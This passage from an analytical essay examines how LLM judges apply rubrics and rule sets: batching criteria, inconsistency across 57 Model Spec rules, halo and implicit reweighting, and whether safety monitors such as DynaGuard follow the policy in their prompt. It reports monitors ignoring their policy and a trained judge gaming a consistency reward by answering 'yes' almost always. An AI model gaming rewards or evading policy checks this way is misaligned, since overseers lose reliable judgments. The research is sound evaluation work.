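|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
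| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

The individual figures are rough because the test used only a fifth of the collection, about 170 coding criteria. If the sample resembles the whole, only about 30 of these are unmet, and balanced accuracy gives them half the weight. This imprecision may be why Kimi did worse with four criteria than with five. Still, every judge in the table lost 15 to 35 points, which is too much to be noise.

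Kimi scored 84.3% on the full coding collection, so a loss of 31 points would leave it at about 53%. A judge that marks every criterion as met would score 50%. Batching may have made these judges pass nearly everything, though a judge that answered at random would also score 50%.

### Fifty-seven rules in one call

This kind of leniency is the main finding of *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). Its 57 one-line rules, such as "Be warm", "Do not lie" and "Don't provide information hazards", are condensed from OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The material to be judged was 500 short exchanges between a user and an AI, drawn from real chats and from two collections of difficult or strange cases.

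The six judges were Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge decided in one call whether a response violated any of the rules, and also judged each rule in a separate call. All calls ran five times at temperature 1, which makes 142,500 separate calls per judge.

The judge answers "yes" (there is a violation), "unsure" or "no", which count as 1, ½ and 0. Write Y_C(s) for its verdict on scenario s with the full set of rules C, and Y_i(s) for its verdict when it sees only rule i. The judge is inconsistent on s if

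Y_C(s) ≠ max over i of Y_i(s)

The maximum is used because breaking one rule counts as breaking the set. If 56 separate calls return "no" and one returns "yes", the verdict on the full set should be "yes". The inconsistency rate is the share of scenarios in which the verdict on the full set differs from the maximum of the separate verdicts.

With two randomly chosen rules, the rate was roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the judge. It rose as the researchers added rules, reaching 40% to 80% with all 57.

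To check whether the cause was trouble combining 57 findings, Liao and colleagues used a prompt that required a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict. The overall verdict nearly always followed from the verdicts on the individual rules, so the judges could combine their findings. But the findings themselves differed from those in the separate calls. Depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it was almost always lower when the judge saw the full set. The largest changes were often for rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational". But all six judges also found fewer violations of "No other objectives", which forbids a model to pursue goals it wasn't given.

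In one scenario, an exhausted parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The AI says melatonin is generally safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose, and adds that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. The first of the 57 rules is "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only this rule, because the response gave specific doses and a personal recommendation for a child's medication. When it saw all 57 rules, it considered the same question, noted that the response lacked a caveat about seeing a pediatrician, and concluded, "I don't see major violations here".

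### How much of the rise is arithmetic?

Some of the growth in inconsistency would occur even if judges read every rule the same way each time. Suppose a response breaks no rule and the judge correctly answers "no" when given the full set, but each separate call on one rule has a 2% chance of a false alarm. A single false alarm makes the judge inconsistent, and the chance of at least one in n independent calls is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 4% for two rules and 68% for 57. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence that judges handle long rule sets badly.

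Liao and colleagues address part of this problem in an appendix. They take the median of the five verdicts on each rule, so a rule counts as violated only if at least three of the verdicts are "violated". The resulting inconsistency rate is close to the original and rises in the same way.

This rules out random false alarms as the main cause, but some false alarms may repeat. A judge might always mark a plain answer to a sum as violating "Be creative", and then all five calls will return the same mistake. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm if each rule has a 2% false-alarm rate.

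| Number of rules | One call per rule | Majority of five, random errors | Majority of five, errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 57 | 68% | 0.4% | 68% |

Repeatable errors are common in at least one other test. When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B nine times on the same coding criteria, it was wrong in most of the runs on 19.8% of them, so a majority vote also gave the wrong answer on those criteria. They also found that GPT-5.4, given one criterion at a time, often treated optional or inapplicable conditions as requirements. A false alarm about "Be creative" would be the same kind of mistake.

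The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence than the curve because it doesn't use a maximum. For each rule, it subtracts the violation rate in the separate calls from the rate in the full-set call. False alarms that a judge raised in both settings would cancel out. The differences therefore show that judges apply a rule differently when it is in the same call as 56 others.

However, the comparison doesn't show which verdict is right. Liao and colleagues note that the Model Spec has no ground truth to check against, so "more lenient" means only that the judge finds fewer violations when given all the rules than when given one at a time. In some of their examples, the single-rule verdict is the doubtful one. In one, a user who feels that nothing is real asks for proof of being a living person, and the AI's suggestions include lightly touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle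 to trigger the gag reflex. When judging only the rule "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", Gemma-4-31B went back and forth at length before finding a violation. When given all the rules, it noted that the response offered grounding techniques and recommended professional help, and found no violation. Asking about a single rule may suggest to the judge that the rule is relevant.

The inconsistency rate also makes small differences look large. Suppose separate calls flag each rule 4% of the time, independently, and the full-set call flags only half of those cases. The judge is then inconsistent in 22% of scenarios, although the two methods' flag rates for any one rule differ by only two percentage points.

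### Should a rule mean the same thing in company?

The formula assumes that a rule's meaning doesn't depend on the rules around it, but lawyers generally assume that it does. Liao and colleagues cite two principles for interpreting statutes, that a text must be read as a whole and that its provisions should be read as compatible with each other.

Their own 57 rules show why. One is "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" and the next is "Be concise and conversational". A full explanation of a tax form may break the second rule if that rule is read alone, and a two-line answer may break the first. If a judge applies each rule at full strength, every possible response may break at least one of them, and the formula then counts "violated" as the only consistent verdict. A sensible reader would expect each rule to give way a little, so some of the leniency, particularly about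 style, may be good interpretation.

The leniency is harder to defend on rules that are meant to be absolute. The original Model Spec ranks its rules in five levels, and neither developers nor users can override the 20 "root" rules at the top. In a further experiment, Liao and colleagues put the ranking in the prompt and ignored any violation found only under lower-ranked rules. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of scenarios at the root level. This suggests that deference to higher rules isn't the whole explanation, though the table above shows that repeatable false alarms on 20 rules could produce a figure that size. Many of the root rules were also barely tested, because few of the 500 scenarios involved topics such as sexual content about minors.

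Another explanation, suggested by the judges' reasoning, is that they give each rule less thought when they have more rules to apply. In one case, the AI tells a passenger who has been drinking to take over driving from a husband who is more drunk. When GPT-OSS-120B considered only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, it spent several paragraphs on whether a "buzzed" driver might be over the legal limit, and found a violation. Given the full set of rules, it dismissed the same one in a few words: "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating." It didn't appeal to any other rule, so the second verdict seems to come from a failure of attention rather than from reading the rules as a whole.

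Gemma's reasoning about the full set of rules averaged 1,600 tokens, or about 28 per rule. That may be enough to dismiss a rule about accents in a text conversation, but it is very little for deciding what counts as regulated medical advice.

### Prompts, training and better rules

If judges skip rules, telling them to consider each one should help. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. The first only asked whether the response violated any rule. The second told the judge to go through the rules one by one before answering, and the third made it write a verdict on each rule. These are the inconsistency rates with all 57 rules.

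| Judge | Plain question | Told to check each rule | Must write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Writing out every verdict helped three judges, made two worse and made no difference to Gemma. The effect was large only for GPT-OSS-120B and, to a lesser degree, Olmo. A complete list of verdicts therefore doesn't prove that the judge examined every rule. In the melatonin case, Haiku produced such a list but, according to the summary of its reasoning, mostly settled on "no" for rules that didn't apply.

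Putting the Model Spec's ranking in the prompt reduced inconsistency for Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Haiku, and did not significantly change it for Olmo.

Training had a larger effect. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring Gemma's full-set verdicts into line with its separate ones. For each training scenario, they estimated from earlier separate calls how likely each overall verdict was to match, and used that probability as the reward:

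reward for "yes" = 1 − Π Pr(separate verdict on rule i is not "yes")

On 500 new scenarios, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Gemma changed 36.4% of its full-set verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate ones, so the change was mostly in the full-set verdicts, as intended. It also reasoned for longer, averaging 2,200 tokens.

This reward treats the separate verdicts as correct even when they are wrong. If a response breaks no rule and each separate call again has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the formula gives a reward of 0.68 for saying the response breaks the rules and at most 0.32 for saying it doesn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained in the same way, became more consistent by answering "yes" almost every time, while Gemma continued to use all three answers. Even so, the lower rate doesn't show whether Gemma's verdicts became more accurate. Liao and colleagues say that training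 the separate verdicts to match the full-set ones would be equally valid, and that designers should make the choice openly.

Yu and colleagues trained judges on a similar principle. The judge marks all the criteria together, while a slowly updated copy of it is given the same reasoning with only one criterion in the prompt. Training pulls the judge's word-by-word predictions toward the copy's. On ResearchQA, the share of Qwen3-8B's scores that were the same whether it marked the criteria together or separately rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. On HealthBench, its joint and separate verdicts also came closer together, but the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1's fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by one point for Qwen3-14B and three points for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 isn't an authority on medicine, but these results are a warning against treating consistency as accuracy.

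The third remedy leaves the judge alone and rewrites the rules. RuleForge, a system built by Liao and colleagues, sets two AI agents against each other. One invents scenarios on which the current rules are ambiguous, and the other amends the rules to remove the ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, twelve versions of Gemma, each told to interpret rules in a different way, judge the scenario. If p_v is the share that return verdict v, then

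ambiguity = − Σ p_v log p_v

This is zero when all twelve agree and greatest when they split evenly among the possible verdicts. A penalty discourages amendments that depart from the intent of the original rules.

The researchers ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two most successful rule sets on new scenarios, with Gemma as the judge. These sets made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of the scenarios where it had been inconsistent, and caused new inconsistencies on about 4%. The improvement is smaller than the one from training, but people can read the rules and decide whether they agree with them.

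They would have reason to look closely. Some of the amendments are sensible. "Be creative" now applies only "when the prompt calls for imagination or creativity", which should prevent false alarms about arithmetic. But one of the two sets also has a new rule for conflicts, which puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second. The parent who asked about melatonin had explicitly refused any talk of doctors, so under this order the response is easier to excuse. In the original Model Spec, users can't override root rules. RuleForge started from a version without the ranking, so the amendment didn't contradict its source, and it incurred no penalty for departing from the intent. Liao and colleagues insist that people must check whatever RuleForge produces and choose the ranking themselves. (Vague rules cause disagreement even among careful human readers, and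 how to tell a bad rule from a bad judge is a subject of its own.)

On the project's website, Liao and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem, because developers usually reward models for following one rule at a time. If so, a judge trained on whole rule sets might do better without any of these repairs. They haven't tested this conjecture.

### Long responses and agent records

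All of Liao's scenarios are short, so they don't test whether judges lose track of a criterion in a long document. RuVerBench offers more direct evidence because its judge checks a single criterion against either a research report, which averages 7,100 tokens, or a coding record, which averages 49,400.

Most judges scored lower on the longer material, and the weaker ones dropped the most. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.4% on reports to 89.4% on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 94.7% to 86.5%, and the small Qwen3.5-35B from 89.3% to 70.8%.

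Coding records differ from reports in more than length. They contain tool calls, failed attempts and repairs, some of which undo earlier steps, and they are judged on different kinds of criteria. The human annotators also did worse on coding, averaging 90.5% compared with 94.5% on reports, so part of the drop reflects harder questions. A cleaner test of length would take one record and one criterion, remove the turns irrelevant to that criterion, and check whether restoring them changes the verdict.

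Individual errors illustrate how a judge can miss violations in long material. One criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the report based on the period the report declared, and missed older evidence inside it. Another criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into one test with parameters. GPT-5.4 detected that the agent had done this for some tests but missed repetitive ones elsewhere in the record.

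In both cases the judge found something that fitted the criterion and missed the exceptions. Length should matter most for criteria like these, which must hold throughout the material. A judge can confirm that a report mentions a side effect by finding one passage, but to confirm that the report never cites anything older than 2019, it has to check every citation. The longer the report, the more chances the judge has to miss an older one.

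Long material and long rubrics may also worsen each other's effects. With four criteria in a call, the judges in the batching table lost only one or two points on reports but 16 to 31 on coding records. Other differences between reports and coding work could also explain some of that gap. Still, a team that grades agent records has good reason to pay for separate calls, or at least to compare the two formats on its own records before putting a whole rubric into one prompt.

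## Does each criterion get the weight the rubric assigns to it?

A judge that reads every criterion correctly can still combine them badly. Suppose a rubric gives 50 points to accuracy, 30 to completeness and 20 to style, and the judge writes down a score for each before giving an overall score. The overall score may still differ from the weighted sum. The judge may let style count for more than 20 points, which is called implicit reweighting. It may also let one general impression influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on halo in human raters to Thorndike in 1920.

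### Recovering the weights

When the criterion scores are visible, we can work out which weights the judge used. In this invented example, a judge scores four essays out of 100.

| Essay | Accuracy (50) | Completeness (30) | Style (20) | Score the rubric requires | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 90 | 56 | 71 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 40 | 71 | 56 |
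| D | 40 | 90 | 40 | 55 | 55 |

The right score for essay B is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 56, but the judge gave it 71. The judge ranked this graceful but inaccurate essay above the accurate essay C, reversing the rubric's order. Yet the judge's four scores average 57, which is the correct average, and two of them are exactly right.

Essay B differs from essay A only in style. Its style score is 50 points higher and its overall score is 25 points higher, so the judge gave style a weight of 25/50, or 0.5. The same calculation gives a weight of 10/50 = 0.2 for accuracy, from essays A and C, and 9/30 = 0.3 for completeness, from essays A and D. The judge swapped the rubric's weights for accuracy and style.

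Real essays rarely differ in only one respect, so researchers use regression, which looks for the weights that best fit all the essays at once. Write a, c and s for an essay's accuracy, completeness and style scores. Then

overall score = b₀ + b₁a + b₂c + b₃s + error

and the regression chooses the values of b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The usual measure of fit is

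R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the overall scores and their mean)

R² measures how much of the variation in the overall scores the criterion scores explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A high R² doesn't show that the judge used the rubric's weights. In the example, R² is 1 because the judge applied the wrong weights with perfect consistency. An audit therefore also has to compare the recovered weights with the rubric's.

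Checking whether a judge follows a rubric's weights requires a rubric that states them. Uyar's weighted biographies had stated weights, but the best-known studies of implicit reweighting used rubrics without any. Those studies show how judges weigh criteria by default, not whether they follow the weights they are given.

### Sarcasm, brevity and wrong facts

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from LMArena users. The benchmark's judge compares a model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The researchers told the judge to compare the answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

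They then took the answers of one small Llama model and made all of them worse in one way at a time, keeping the judge's instructions the same. GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, did most of the rewriting and was instructed not to change the facts. For the factual errors, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand.

| Change to every answer | Loss of benchmark score |
|---|---|
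| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

These changes differ in size. Sarcasm affects every sentence, while a single wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors, and its verdict on an answer whose error it missed can't show how much weight it gives correctness. The correctness scores could help here. If they fell while the overall verdict barely moved, the judge noticed the errors but gave correctness little weight, whereas if they didn't fall, it missed the errors.

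The loss from compression is harder to explain away. Conciseness was one of the five criteria, so shorter answers should have gained something on it, but their losses elsewhere far outweighed any gain.

Feuer and colleagues also compared criterion scores with overall scores across the benchmark's models, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They conclude that judges implicitly favor style and completeness, but these correlations don't measure how much weight the judges gave each criterion. If a judge based its overall score only on completeness, and the models with complete answers also wrote well, style would correlate strongly with the overall score without affecting it. The models ranged from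 GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that is presumably worse at nearly everything, so most qualities probably rose together. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative because conciseness didn't rise with the others.

Calling any of this a bias also assumes that some other weighting was correct. Pan and colleagues compare two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single way. Each answer is better on two of the rubric's four qualities. If the two that favor the first answer have weights of 35 each and the other two have 15 each, the first answer wins by 70 to 30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. A rubric that lists the qualities without weights is consistent with both results. Most people would still object to a judge that penalizes sarcasm much more than falsehood,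 but their objection would be based on their own priorities, not the rubric.

### Schematic adherence

A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied regression to the same benchmark in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. In a single call, their judges rated each pair of answers on the five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. The study regresses the overall verdict on the criterion scores and calls the resulting R² *schematic adherence*. It uses the better of two regressions: a simple weighted sum of the scores, and a more flexible formula that adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores. The flexible formula can capture a judge that, for example, gives weight to style only when the answer is correct.

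| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², flexible formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

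Most rows of the table don't justify Feuer and colleagues' inference that many judges don't carry out the rubric they receive. Their prompt told the judge to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain", so a judge that followed instructions would change its weights from question to question. A single formula for all the questions can't represent those changes. In an extreme case, a judge might put all the weight on correctness for half the questions and all the weight on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the regression gives each a weight of 0.5 and R² is only 0.5, although every verdict follows exactly from the criterion scores.

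Missing data can also lower R². Software extracted the scores from the judge's text and recorded a tie whenever extraction failed. For DeepSeek without reasoning, extraction failed for 13% to 21% of the criterion scores, depending on the setting. If a random fifth of the scores become ties and the overall verdicts are unaffected, a perfect R² falls to 0.8. Combined with the extreme case of changing weights, it falls to 0.4.

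DeepSeek's R² of about 0.1 is well below even that, so its overall verdicts probably had little to do with the criterion scores it had just written. But DeepSeek is a reasoning model that was run with its reasoning switched off, and switching it on roughly tripled the share of variance explained. The paper's abstract emphasizes that more than 90% was unexplained, but that figure comes from the worst-performing judge in its worst setting.

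The rankings look much more orderly than the individual verdicts. After the benchmark turns the verdicts into ratings for each model, the criterion ratings explain 99.8% of the variation in the overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the judges' uncertainty. Averaging alone would hide much of it, because errors on hundreds of questions largely cancel. The ranking of models may therefore be sound even when you can learn little from a single verdict.

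### Factor collapse and halo

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* also reports factor collapse, meaning that scores for supposedly different criteria behave almost like one score. The rank correlation, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

This seems hard to reconcile with the low R² values. If a judge's scores for correctness and style were nearly identical on each answer, any weights would give nearly the same total, so changing weights couldn't explain a low R². DeepSeek's verdicts would have to depend on something other than its criterion scores. If the scores are similar only after averaging over each model's answers, the weights could still matter.

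Halo would produce such correlations, but so would a perfect judge, because good qualities do occur together. A model that misunderstands the question will often write an answer that is wrong, incomplete and muddled. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard measure of how strongly the ten verdicts go together was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the known correct ones. In simulations, changing only the set of answers moved the measure from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed the same. A correlation between criteria therefore means little unless it is compared with the correlation for correct verdicts, or at least human ones, on the same answers.

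*LLM Judges as Raters* compares newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with human raters. Trained human raters' scores for different traits of the same school essays correlated at 0.54 to 0.74, so high correlations aren't unique to LLM judges. To isolate halo, the study subtracts from each score the value expected from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then correlates the remainders. On one set of essays, the median LLM judge had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, the median judge had a halo of 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

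An earlier comparison in the same study pointed the other way, with judges at 0.26 and humans at 0.15 on average, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. The measure is also sensitive to which raters are included, since the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calculation left out the LLM judges. The study therefore leaves the question open, and there is no good evidence yet that newer judges show more halo than trained people.

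### Confusing one criterion with another

Damaging a text in one respect is a more direct test, because the scores for other criteria should not change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* on 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. (NLG stands for natural language generation.) GPT-4 introduced 18 kinds of damage, and people checked a sample to see which criteria each kind should affect. The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 deducted for three kinds of damage when the prompt defined each criterion in detail.

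| Damage | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | No contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |

GPT-3.5 confused the criteria it was judging. A false statement about which tablet someone should buy lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, though it has no bearing on grammar. Spelling mistakes, which are faults in fluency, lowered the coherence score by more than a point. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should hurt coherence most, but it hardly affected that score.

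GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Telling the models to rely only on the criterion in the prompt helped slightly and inconsistently. Even with no criterion in the prompt, the models reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions, which suggests that they apply a default standard that includes both, whatever the criterion.

Both models are obsolete, and no one seems to have repeated the whole experiment on current judges. Repeating it would be cheap, and the design avoids the main weakness of the correlation studies because the researcher decides which quality changes.

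### When the weights are unstable

Correlated criteria also make the recovered weights unreliable. In essays A and D of the worked example, accuracy and style have the same score, so the judge's overall scores are correct even though it swapped their weights. If every essay were like these, the swap would be undetectable.

With two criteria whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty in each weight grows by a factor of

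1 / √(1 − ρ²)

When scores on two criteria have a correlation of 0.93, the standard errors of their estimated weights are 2.7 times as large as with uncorrelated scores, so an audit needs about seven times as many essays to reach the same precision. In a small sample, the estimated weight of style might be twice that of accuracy, and adding a few more essays might reverse the ratio.

The solution is to build texts in which the qualities vary independently. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did this with candidate profiles, assigning each attribute at random so that the regression weights measure its effect on the score. The model took off 0.7 points for skills far from those the job required and 0.3 points for close substitutes. Essays are harder to construct than candidate profiles, but rewriting the same essay with and without factual errors, in both good and bad prose, would separate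 the qualities in much the same way.

### Weights in newer judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much weight 21 recent judges give to different attributes. The judges chose between the answers in 50,013 pairs, then compared the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, with a separate call for each attribute. Weights fitted to these comparisons predicted about 82% of the overall choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same in two halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

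Judges can agree on how two answers compare on individual criteria and still prefer different answers. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found plan A more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 on which was better. Different weights explain only part of the disagreement, because judges also sometimes disagree about how the answers compare on a criterion. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate.

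These were default weights, since the judges had no rubric. Cao and colleagues then gave four of the judges a rubric that listed the six most important attributes for the type of data, and scored how closely the judges' weights matched the target weights, where 100 is a perfect match. The score rose from 51 to 72 for Qwen3.5-27B, from 60 to 74 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 70 to 72 for Llama-4-Scout, and fell from 59 to 54 for Qwen3.5-4B. They conclude that rubrics give no direct control over the weights, which is fair, but two of the four judges moved a long way toward the target even though the rubric named the criteria without weighting them. They did not test how far a judge would move if the rubric stated weights such as "50, 30, 20".

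Reasoning models seem to combine criteria faithfully when the rule is explicit. Pan and colleagues told four of them to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Four human raters, who agreed on each criterion, found a trade-off in all 23 pairs of answers, so the judges should never have named a winner. GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 valid responses, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. But every verdict from all four judges followed from the judge's own criterion scores.

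In those cases the judge combined its criterion scores correctly, but the scores themselves were wrong by the human standard. Where people rated one answer more helpful and the other less harmful, the judge rated one answer at least as good on both criteria. A halo effect would produce this pattern, because a judge that favors an answer overall overlooks its faults. So would a real disagreement between the judge and people about the criteria, and 23 pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right.

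### Letting software do the sum

The simplest way to enforce the weights is to have software add up the criterion scores, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in their training runs. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing systems of this kind typically weight every criterion equally, so although they apply the weights exactly, often nobody chose those weights.

Adding up the judge's scores in software doesn't remove halo from them. In the earlier rubric, with weights of 50 for accuracy, 30 for completeness and 20 for style, suppose the judge's accuracy score is really 60% accuracy and 40% style, because good prose makes claims sound true. Then 20 of the 50 points for accuracy depend on style. The effective weights are 30 for accuracy, 30 for completeness and 40 for style, even though the software applied the assigned weights correctly. A regression on the judge's own scores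 would still return 50, 30 and 20. Only an outside check on the accuracy scores, such as planting errors in well-written essays, would expose the problem.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces this leakage. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the median halo of six cheaper judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they scored Brazilian exam essays this way, and five of the six improved.

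## Do safety monitors apply the policy they are given?

Safety policies rarely need weights, because breaking one rule is normally enough for a violation. But a monitor can make a more basic error than misweighting rules: it can flag whatever it learned in training to treat as harmful, regardless of the policy in its prompt.

Some safety monitors are trained on a fixed policy. Llama Guard has 14 built-in categories of harm, and users can exempt a category, but any larger change requires retraining the model (Piao, Yan and colleagues, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026). Policy-reading monitors instead receive the rules in their prompt. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two of these, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. A video game forum, to use an example from OpenAI's *Introducing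 gpt-oss-safeguard*, could write a policy about posts on cheating, and could revise it the next day without retraining the model. DynaGuard, a smaller monitor with versions of 4 and 8 billion parameters, checks conversations against rules that the user writes. TechInformed reports OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still be more accurate than policy-reading monitors on some complex risks.

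A monitor that is given a policy can still ignore it and rely on what it learned in training. In most training examples, what breaks the policy is also something most people would call harmful or rude, so a model can get nearly all the labels right by learning to spot bad content without using the policy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a shortcut can work, using a classifier that sees only which words a case contains and not the policy. On DynaBench, the benchmark that accompanies DynaGuard, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.982, which means it scored a random violation above a random compliant case 98% of the time. DynaGuard's training examples come from the same collection as the benchmark.

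To test the fallback directly, Piao and colleagues had people label 62 pairs of nearly identical images under five policies, ranging from one that allows practically everything to one that forbids pictures of a kiss. Under the loosest policy every image is safe, yet the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified only 47% as safe. QwenGuard-7B, a version with safety training on fixed categories, classified 16% as safe. The loosest policy mentions exceptions for incitement and harassment, but these can't explain why QwenGuard-7B flagged five out of six images.

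Fine-tuning Qwen on the strictest written policy didn't teach it to apply the other four. Its F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right, rose from 70 to 84 under the strictest policy. Under the others, it changed by seven points or less, rising for some and falling for others.

### Removing the violated rule

If a monitor flags a conversation because of rule 7, deleting rule 7 should change the verdict to "safe". *LPG* applies this test to three monitors. The verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the same model with thinking switched on, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

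The meaning of these percentages depends on the denominator, which the paper describes only as "the unsafe subset". A monitor that misses a violation outputs "safe" before the deletion and probably after it too. If such cases counted as successes, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 100%.

The paper's other figures help here. Write TP for the share of all examples that are violations the monitor caught. The definitions of accuracy and F1 imply

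TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 63.05% and an F1 of 26.88%, TP is 6.8%. About half of the original DynaBench examples are violations, and the version used here turns 30% of those into safe ones by deleting rules, which leaves violations at roughly 34% of the total. Qwen3-4B therefore caught only about a fifth of them. If the misses counted as successes, its score would be around 80% or higher. If they counted as failures, it could be at most 20%. The reported 64% fits neither, so the denominator is presumably the cases that the monitor had flagged at first, and misses don't inflate the rate. (This assumes that the probe used the same data as the accuracy figures, which the matching F1 scores suggest.)

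The three rates then describe very different sets of cases. Multiplying each rate by the estimated share of violations caught gives the share of all violations that the monitor judged correctly both with and without the rule.

| Monitor | Violations caught (estimate) | Turned safe when the rule was gone | Right both times (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 64% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 62% | 82% | 51% |
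| DynaGuard-8B | 53% | 36% | 19% |

The paper concludes that DynaGuard's specialized training eroded its ability to reason about policies. That seems too strong, since DynaGuard was right both times somewhat more often than plain Qwen3-4B, which flagged very little. Still, when DynaGuard flagged something, the rule it was supposed to enforce usually made no difference to its verdict. Thinking improved results far more than specialized training did.

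Some of the verdicts that stayed "unsafe" may have been correct. DynaBench policies have 13.8 rules on average, and they can overlap. For example, if "do not recommend doses" is deleted, a reply about doses may still break "do not give medical advice". The researchers deleted every rule that an example was labeled as violating, but if the labels missed a violated rule, that rule stayed in the policy and "unsafe" was still the correct verdict.

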